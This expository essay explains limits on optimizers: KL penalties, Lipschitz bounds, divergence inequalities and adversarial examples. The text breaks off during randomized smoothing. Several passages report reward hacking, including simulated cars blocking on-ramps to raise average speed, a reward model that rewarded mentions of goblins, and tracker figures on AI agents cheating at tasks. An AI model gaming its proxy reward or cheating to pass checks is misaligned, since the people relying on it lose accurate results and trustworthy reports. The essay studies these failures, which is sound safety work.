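# Constraining what an optimizer may change versus constraining what it produces

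## What are the two kinds of limit?

An optimizer is any process that searches for settings that raise a score. Gradient descent does this by adjusting the weights of a neural network (the numbers that fix what the network computes) in small steps, each chosen to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A program that compares many plans and picks the highest-scoring one is also an optimizer. People who run such a search usually start from a system they trust and want to improve it without losing what made it trustworthy. They can limit either what the optimizer may change or how far its results may move from the original system.

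### Controls, map and results

Any such optimizer has three parts. The control variables are whatever it sets directly, such as weights, the pixels of an input image, a random noise vector or an action. A map turns those settings into results. The map can be a neural network, the sampler of an image generator (the procedure that turns random noise into a picture) or an environment such as a road system. A proxy reward then gives each result a number. It stands in for the true reward, which is what people want but is usually too slow, expensive or vague to compute.

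A control limit is a bound or penalty on how far the control variables may move. An output limit is a bound or penalty on how far the distribution of results may move from a reference. It applies to a distribution because most of these systems are random. The same prompt can produce many different answers, so measuring the change means comparing how probable each answer was before and after optimization. The distance between the optimized distribution and the reference is called the drift.

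Shower taps can have either kind of limit. Some have a stop that keeps the handle from turning past a certain point, which is a control limit. Others have a thermostatic valve that senses the temperature of the mixed water and holds it near a set value, which is an output limit. Both normally prevent scalding. But if somebody turns up the boiler, the handle stop may no longer prevent it, because the plumbing is the map from handle position to water temperature, and the same position now gives hotter water.

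The same split appears in several parts of machine learning:

| Task | Controls | Map and results | A control limit | An output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling an image classifier | Pixels of one photo | Classifier, giving label probabilities | No pixel changes by more than a set amount | Label probabilities stay near those for the original photo |
| Steering an image generator | Starting noise | Sampler, giving pictures | Noise stays close to its usual range | The mix of pictures stays near the original generator's |
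| Fine-tuning a language model | Weights | Network, giving text | Weights stay near their old values | Text probabilities stay near the old model's |
| Training an agent | Action probabilities | Environment, giving a course of events | Action probabilities stay near the old ones | Time spent in each situation stays near what it was |

The line between controls and results depends on how much of the world one counts as part of the map from one to the other. For a chatbot, the text is the result. If the same model writes commands that a computer executes, the text is a control, and the results are effects such as deleted files and sent emails. A penalty that keeps the text close to the old model's is then an output limit if the weights are treated as the controls, and a control limit if the text is.

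### Why limit an optimizer at all?

Nobody would need either limit if the score captured exactly what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples where it doesn't, such as using user ratings to measure how helpful a conversation is, or unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) to measure whether code works. These measures are reasonable for the behaviour their designers had in mind, but they can fail when optimization produces behaviour nobody expected.

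*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When reinforcement learning maximized average speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway ran freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic did not reveal that average speed was a bad measure when cars did.

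This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward goes up while the true objective gets worse. Proxies learned from data are vulnerable for much the same reason. Early in training, a high score tends to go with real quality, but strong optimization pushes the system towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial features come to dominate the scores of these outputs. Such features can be arbitrary. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on that reward learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on the resulting text, and several versions ended up persistently mentioning goblins.

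Reward hacking remains common in some current systems and rare in others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, it listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

An optimizer has to drift from the system it started with in order to improve on it, just as a better driver drives differently from the average one. But the proxy is good evidence about results close to the familiar ones and poor evidence about results far from them, so it makes sense to stop the drift, or at least penalize distance, before the proxy becomes unreliable.

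### Policies and where they lead

In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the system can be in, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The base policy is the trusted system used as the reference for measuring drift. In the traffic simulator, it is a standard model of human driving, and for a chatbot it is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

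Running a policy produces a trajectory: a state, an action, the state that follows, another action, and so on. Trajectories differ from run to run, because the policy and often the environment are random. The occupancy measure averages over them. It records how much of its time a policy spends, on average, in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues use the usual version, which gives later steps less weight:

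$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,p_t(s,a),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a system following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The first step is $t = 0$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first three steps have weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The weights add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution.

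A policy's return is its overall reward, and it equals the average reward under the policy's occupancy measure when both weight the steps in the same way. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward that depends on states and actions, including a true reward that nobody has written down. This makes the occupancy measure a natural choice for limiting an agent's output. The policy itself describes only what the agent does in a given state, and how often the agent reaches that state also depends on the environment.

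### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Three measures of drift recur in this field. Write $Q$ for the base distribution and $P$ for the new one.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x (P(x)-Q(x))^2/Q(x)$, squares each change and divides it by the base probability, so a change to a rare outcome counts much more than an equal change to a common one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is the average under $P$ of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

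All three are f-divergences, a family that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes. Each f-divergence applies some function to the ratio $P/Q$ and averages the result under $Q$. Of the three, only total variation is a distance in the strict sense, since it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

Suppose a system has three possible outcomes, with base probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and optimization changes them to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The table gives each outcome's contribution, rounded to three places.

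| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $Q$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| New, $P$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | **0.200** |
| $\chi^2(P\|Q)$ | 0.057 | 0 | 0.400 | **0.457** |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, nats | −0.168 | 0 | 0.330 | **0.161** |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, nats | 0.236 | 0 | −0.110 | **0.126** |

Total variation counts the loss at A and the gain at C equally. Seven eighths of the chi-squared total comes from C, a rare outcome whose probability tripled.

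The last two rows give different values for the same pair of distributions because KL depends on its direction. The difference is small here, but it can be infinite. If the new system drops outcome C and moves to (0.8, 0.2, 0), then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is only 0.107, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite because the base system still produces C. Developers of language models normally penalize $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which penalizes a model lightly for narrowing its range of outputs and heavily for producing things the base model would almost never have produced.

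*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) collects the standard inequalities between these measures, including that $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is at least twice the square of total variation and at most $\chi^2(P\|Q)$. A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL, which in turn guarantees a small total variation. In the example, the KL is 0.161, which lies between the bounds of 0.08 and 0.457.

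The guarantee does not work in reverse. Take the base probabilities (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) and again move 0.2 from the first outcome to the third. Total variation is still 0.2, but KL rises to 0.90 nats and chi-squared to about 40. The third outcome has gone from one case in a thousand to one in five, the kind of change that a blocked on-ramp represents. The size assigned to that change depends on the measure.

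### Constraint or penalty

A limit of either kind can be a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint fixes a maximum distance, and the optimizer takes the best proxy reward available within it. A penalty leaves every distance open and charges for it. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model built from people's preferences. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, leaving out the prompt, the optimizer maximizes

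$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the price of one nat of drift. The best possible $P$ has a simple form: the new probability of each output is proportional to its base probability times $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. Every extra point of proxy reward multiplies an output's odds by the same factor, and a lower price makes the factor larger.

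*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a small model of reward hacking. The base system nearly always gives a good output, with true reward 0, and occasionally gives one of several bad outputs, with true reward −1. An automated judge supplies the proxy reward. It correctly scores the good output 0 but mistakenly gives every bad output a positive score.

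Suppose 1% of the base system's outputs are bad and the judge scores them at +1. Someone who checked the judge against 50 outputs from the base system would have about a 60% chance of seeing no bad outputs and so missing the fault. With $\lambda = 1$, optimization raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 2.7%. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it rises to 60%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ to 99.6%.

The same model shows the difference between a penalty and a constraint. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 but the judge scores bad outputs at +5, the share of bad outputs is again 60%, because only the ratio of reward to $\lambda$ matters. A hard constraint of 0.1 nats would have held the share to about 8%, however large the judge's mistake. A penalty fixes how much each unit of drift subtracts from the score, but the amount of drift still depends on the reward, so somebody who chose $\lambda$ for one reward model can't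 assume that it will allow the same amount of drift with the next. Whatever $P$ the penalty selects does have the highest expected reward among all those that drift no further, so a constraint set at that amount of drift would have selected it too. Penalties are popular largely because the optimizer can conveniently treat them as one more term in the score.

Control limits are also more convenient, because a designer can read off exactly how much a pixel or a weight has changed, while measuring the results is often harder. Laidlaw and colleagues could not directly compute the distance between two occupancy measures in their environments, so they trained a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's and estimated the distance from its outputs. There would be little reason to do this if a limit on the controls also kept the results close. How far the results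 can still move under such a limit depends on the map from controls to results, as it did with the shower and the boiler.

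## When does a limit on the controls bound the results?

Several properties of the map from controls to results can make a limit on the controls bound the results too, and they bound different distances.

### Maps that stretch by a limited amount

The simplest assumption is that the map isn't too steep. A function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L$ if

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs, where the double bars stand for some chosen measure of size, such as ordinary length. The smallest $L$ that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. If a tap warms the water by at most 2 degrees for each degree of turn, then $L=2$, and a stop at 10 degrees of turn keeps the water within 20 degrees of its starting temperature.

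Most functions of interest are chains of simpler ones, and the stretching compounds. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for combining bounds: they multiply when one function feeds into another, and they add when a network adds the outputs of two functions. So twelve layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 2 can together stretch them by a factor of $2^{12}=4{,}096$, and an input change of 0.001 could move the output by about 4. The addition rule matters because modern networks usually add each layer's output to its input. A layer that only copied its input would then turn $x$ into $2x$, so even layers that don't stretch distances on their own can each contribute a factor of 2. Stretching also multiplies over time in a system whose output becomes its next input, such as an unstable linear system.

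For a network built from matrices and ReLUs, a Lipschitz bound is easy to calculate. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which never increases a distance. A matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a bound for the whole network.

The product is often far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it was too large by factors from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. The paper also gives an example in which the first layer computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so the second layer always outputs zero and the true Lipschitz constant is zero. Multiplying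 the norms amounts to assuming that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. No efficient method computes the exact constant for an arbitrary network, so in practice people use bounds that are too high. Such a bound is still valid, but it may fail to certify a stable network.

All this treats the input as the control. If the optimizer changes the weights instead, the relevant map runs from weights to output with the input held fixed, and it needs a constant of its own. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, quote one for plain layered ReLU networks. If no weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the changes in the output's coordinates add up to at most

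$$(W\|x\|_\infty+1)\,W\,N^2R^{\,N-1}\,\varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $W$ the largest number of neurons in a layer, $R$ a cap on how much each layer stretches, and $\|x\|_\infty$ the largest entry of the input. For twelve layers of 100 neurons with $R=2$ and inputs no larger than 1, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about 3 billion. Guaranteeing an output change below 1 would mean holding every weight to within about a third of a billionth of its old value, which would leave very little room for training.

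### Transformers with a guaranteed bound

One response is to build the network so that its bound stays small. Newhouse and colleagues tried this with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An ordinary transformer has no finite Lipschitz bound because attention, the component that passes information between tokens, can respond more and more steeply as its inputs grow. They rescaled attention, replaced the plain addition around each layer with a weighted average, and removed the normalization steps. They also capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step, so that the bound for the whole network follows from the caps.

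This worked well on small problems. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on held-out Shakespeare text. An image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the roughly 45% accuracy of a conventionally trained one whose bound was 7,618.8. The results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
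|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens the model predicted correctly, and activations are the numbers that pass between layers. The model in the last row also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one.

A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues think it may be very loose, since the largest activation they saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. That is decent evidence that ordinary text comes nowhere near the worst case, but weaker evidence about an optimizer, which may search for inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain. For now, the transformer with a useful guarantee is much less accurate, and it is unclear how much of that gap a tighter calculation of the bound could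 close.

### Limiting a distribution instead of a point

Even a tight Lipschitz bound may limit the wrong distance. It keeps each result near the one that the original controls would have produced, whereas drift compares how probable the results are. The data-processing inequality bounds drift directly and assumes nothing about steepness. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions of the controls, and let $g(P)$ and $g(Q)$ be the distributions of results after the controls pass through the same map $g$. Then

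$$\mathrm{KL}(g(P)\,\|\,g(Q))\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The map may be discontinuous, and it may add randomness. The inequality still holds because KL divergence measures how easily someone could tell from samples which distribution they came from. Anyone who sees the controls can run the map to get the results, so seeing only the results can't make the distributions easier to tell apart. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence satisfy the same kind of inequality.

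Suppose the outcomes A, B and C from the earlier example are three settings of the noise in an image generator, and optimization changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), a KL of 0.161 nats. The KL between the new and old distributions of pictures depends on how the generator maps noise to pictures. If each setting gives a different picture, the KL is also 0.161. If only A and B give the same picture, it falls to 0.154. If only A and C give the same picture, it is zero, because the probability of each picture hasn't changed.

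Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, use the inequality to steer image generators. They freeze a generator and train a small network that adds a shift $f(x)$ to each random noise vector $x$, so that the generated images score higher on a reward model. Computing the KL between the old and new distributions of images is infeasible, so they penalize the KL between the old and new noise, which is an upper bound on it. They approximate this bound by half the average squared length of the shift.

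The approximation requires the shift to vary slowly from one noise vector to the next. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L<1$ and the noise has $d$ entries, the error is at most $d(-\ln(1-L)-L)$. For 16,384 entries, this bound is 0.8 nats at $L=0.01$ but 88 nats at $L=0.1$, so a short average shift guarantees a small KL only when $L$ is very small. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing the shift from a Gaussian distribution. The penalty then has an exact formula and, by the data-processing inequality, is an upper bound on the KL of the noise.

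Limiting how far each noise vector moves gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose a generator with one noise variable produces a defective picture whenever the noise is within a millionth of a multiple of 0.01. Ordinary noise falls that close about once in 5,000 draws. An optimizer that rounds every draw to the nearest multiple of 0.01 never moves the noise by more than 0.005, but makes every picture defective. A limit on the noise distribution's KL divergence from ordinary noise would rule this out, because the rounded noise takes only isolated values, which makes the divergence infinite.

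*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, two noise vectors that are close together need not lead to image distributions that are close together. They can do so under an extra assumption about how the model maps noise to images, for example that the sampler is linear and adds fresh noise at each step.

The inequality also requires the map from controls to results to stay the same. Steering a frozen generator meets this requirement. Fine-tuning is harder to fit, because changing the weights changes the map from prompts to text. Treating the weights as the controls doesn't help, because the KL between point masses at two different settings, one before training and one after, is infinite.

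### Adding up a long sequence

For a language model, a limit on each token is much easier to check than a limit on whole texts. The chain rule for KL connects them. If $P$ is the new model and $Q$ the base model, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot|c_t)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|c_t))\big]$$

where $c_t$ is the context at position $t$, meaning the prompt and the text so far. The total drift is the sum of the average drifts at each position. It requires no assumption about how the model works inside.

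Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider texts of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at every token. By the chain rule, the KL between whole texts is at most 0.41 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which is the earlier relation between KL and total variation turned around, then gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}\approx 0.45.$$

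So the probability of any yes-or-no property of the text, such as whether it contains working malware, can change by at most about 45 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee from what looks like a very strict limit. It is still much better than adding up total variation token by token, which gives 0.007 per token and 29 over the whole text, a useless bound because total variation can never exceed 1. With the same limit per token, the bound from Pinsker's inequality grows with the square root of the length and stops being informative at 20,000 tokens, where it reaches 1.

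A tighter bound exists for rare properties. Applying the data-processing inequality to whether the text has the property shows that 0.41 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 4%. That is well below 45%, but still about 40,000 times the original probability.

Li and colleagues point out that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens. In the earlier example, where one outcome's probability rose from one in a thousand to one in five, the KL was 0.90 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.67 on the total variation, but the actual value was 0.2.

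The average in the chain rule runs over the contexts that the new model reaches. Checking the per-token KL only on text from the base model can therefore miss drift in contexts that the base model seldom reaches. A limit that holds in every context avoids this problem, but it is much stricter than a limit on the total. Li and colleagues prove that no bound on the total implies a bound on the worst token. In their proof, the two models differ by 1 nat in a single context that comes up with probability $p$ and agree everywhere else, so the total is $p$ nats. If $p$ is one in a million, whole texts from the two models are almost indistinguishable on average, but the new model still behaves quite differently in that context. If users later start sending prompts that lead there, the measured total will no longer describe the drift they see.

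The chain rule also applies to agents. If the environment responds to each action as it did before, its responses add nothing to the KL between the old and new distributions over whole courses of events, so that KL is the sum of the average KLs of the actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers use inequalities like these to bound how much an update improves a policy.

### Small steps in different directions

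Many optimizers move in small steps, and for these there is a good approximation to the drift. Suppose the controls $\theta$ determine a distribution $p_\theta$ that varies smoothly with them. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\ln p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\ln p_\theta(x)^{\top}\big].$$

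$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the log-probabilities of the outputs respond to each control and to combinations of them.

A system tosses two coins, and its controls are each coin's log-odds of heads. One coin is fair and the other lands heads once in a thousand tosses. The Fisher information for a coin with probability $p$ of heads is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the fair coin and about 0.001 for the biased one. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 produces 0.00125 nats of drift for the fair coin and 0.000005 for the biased one, so the same step produces 250 times as much for the fair coin.

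Deep networks respond far more unevenly across directions than this. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) analysed the eigenvalues of $F$, which give the strength of the response along each of its principal directions. In its analysis, the average eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ as the layers' width $M$ grows, while the largest grows in proportion to $M$. At a width of 1,000, the largest is on the order of a million times the average. A limit on the length of a weight change applies equally in every direction, so a limit tight enough for the most sensitive directions is needlessly tight for almost all the others.

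*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation on small changes to the activations inside 11 language models. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also found that the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between the 2nd and the 80th, so a step along the 80th direction causes about a fortieth as much drift as an equal step along the 2nd.

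These changes were deliberately small, and the formula becomes unreliable as steps grow. Small steps can also add up quickly, because the KL depends on the square of the distance. If $F$ stays roughly constant, a hundred equal steps in the same direction, each 0.0001 nats from the one before, end about 1 nat from the start, rather than the 0.01 nats obtained by adding up the steps. An optimizer that measures each step from its latest position therefore needs a separate check on its distance from the base model.

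### Large moves that change nothing

A control limit can also be too strict, forbidding changes that have no effect on the results. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes a common case. Multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same amount.

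A ReLU network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, can compute $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$. It returns the same output for every input whether $u=v=1$ or $u=1000$ and $v=0.001$, although the weights differ by about 999. A limit of 1 on the weight change would rule out moving from the first version to the second, even though the outputs stay the same. The limit would also restrict the outputs differently in each version. Adding 0.01 to $v$, which the limit allows, changes the output for the input 1 from 1 to 1.01 in the first version and from 1 to 11 in the second.

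Gonon and colleagues note that this rescaling can make the distance between weights arbitrarily large without changing the functions they compute. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) raised a similar objection to judging a trained network by how sharply its error rises when the weights change. Changing the coordinates of the weights can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one without altering any prediction. Activations have the same problem. Picozzi explains that any invertible linear change to a hidden layer leaves the model's behaviour the same if later layers compensate for it.

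Rescaling a network's weights can also change its Lipschitz bound without changing the function it computes. Scaling a whole layer up and the next one down leaves the product of spectral norms unchanged, but scaling individual neurons by different amounts does not. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. One can also search for the scaling that makes the bound smallest. For a three-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits, this search cut the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in about half a minute. A more elaborate method took nearly five minutes to reach 17.88.

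Another remedy is to use a distance that ignores rescaling. Gonon and colleagues multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output, then compare the two networks' lists of products. In the two-weight example, the only product is 1 both before and after rescaling, so the distance is zero. They prove that the network's output changes by at most this distance times the largest entry of the input or 1, whichever is larger. The guarantee holds as long as no weight changes sign. It covers many image networks but not attention, so it does not yet apply to transformers.

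## Do small changes to an input keep the output close?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. With an image classifier, the limit on how much each pixel may change is often so small that people can't tell the altered photo from the original, yet the classifier's answer can change completely.

### The early findings

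Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photos as ostriches.

Random changes caused far fewer errors than changes chosen to cause them. One small network in the study read handwritten digits, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Chosen changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made it misread every image in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 made it misread 5% of the images.

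Changes that fooled one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits, then took the changes that fooled one network and enlarged them to a size of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the digits altered this way, compared with 2.7% of digits altered with random noise of the same size.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers. Multiplied together, these bounds come to about 790,000, which is too large to rule out a small change to the input causing a large change in the output.

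### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the change that raises the score most adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. The score then rises by

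$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,n\,m$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit on each value stays the same as images get larger, but the possible change in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The chosen change moves the score by $150{,}528\times 0.01/255\approx 5.9$. If the score is the log-odds that the photo shows a cat, this is enough to raise the probability of a cat from 5% to 95%.

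If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, nearly all the effects cancel. If the weights are all the same size, the score typically moves by about $0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx 0.015$, and the probability of a cat stays at about 5%. The chosen change is within the same limit but moves the score 388 times as far.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise has to be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ to fool a linear classifier, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface separating inputs with different labels, curves only slightly.

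Running more random tests doesn't solve the problem, because in the example the chance that random signs produce even a tenth of the chosen change's effect is below one in $10^{326}$. An optimizer doesn't rely on chance, since the gradient shows which way to move each value.

Training on random changes doesn't help much against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit-reading network misclassified 89.4% of them. When they trained such a network on images with random changes of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2%. Adversarial training, which keeps generating new adversarial examples against the network and training it on them, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

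A limit on how much an optimizer may change an input can look safe under random changes but may be unsafe under changes chosen to raise a score. This applies to any optimizer, including one that adjusts the starting noise of an image generator. Reward hacking can exploit the same kind of weakness as an attack without anyone intending one.

Researchers dispute whether linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the explanation requires an image and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction.

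*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. It suggests that networks represent many features with overlapping patterns of activity, so an optimizer can disturb one feature by slightly changing all those that overlap with it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that the set of images a network classifies as a cat with high confidence has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it. Szegedy and colleagues measured the gap between the effects of chosen and random changes directly, so that result doesn't depend on either explanation.

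### When pixels are the wrong measure

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a limit on pixel changes can fail at its purpose, which is to keep the altered image showing the same thing. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A model that has learned to ignore changes of that size still classifies it as a 3.

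They also tested a digit classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, it would give the correct label and would not change it if each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The model's label matched people's on only 12% of the edited images.

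The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same in cases where it should have changed. A limit on the output wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the model still gave the same label.

Few people would call a change of 0.4 imperceptible, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trade-off with much smaller changes. Even models trained to resist only changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the researchers' edited digits. On automatically generated edits of up to 0.4 that people read as a new digit, the ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a network designed to be robust agreed 8% of the time.

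Photos have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photo. The noise was imperceptible, but both changes had the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so any limit on length that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

Pixel distance can also be large when people notice no difference. Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible, but the picture looks the same. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, point out that small rotations and distortions can fool classifiers with changes that are large in pixel distance but hard to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes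 colour changes that stay invisible at larger pixel distances because they follow how people perceive colour.

A better distance would help, but how different two images look to people is hard to compute. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) approximates this difference with a neural network. The approximation may have weak spots of its own, which an optimizer could exploit.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same thing closer together than images of different things, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one, so a designer who could write down the ideal control limit would already have solved the task.

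### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomized smoothing accepts an imperfect distance and makes a limit on it effective. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier. To label an image, they add random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the next most common has probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change as long as the change to the image is shorter than

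$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

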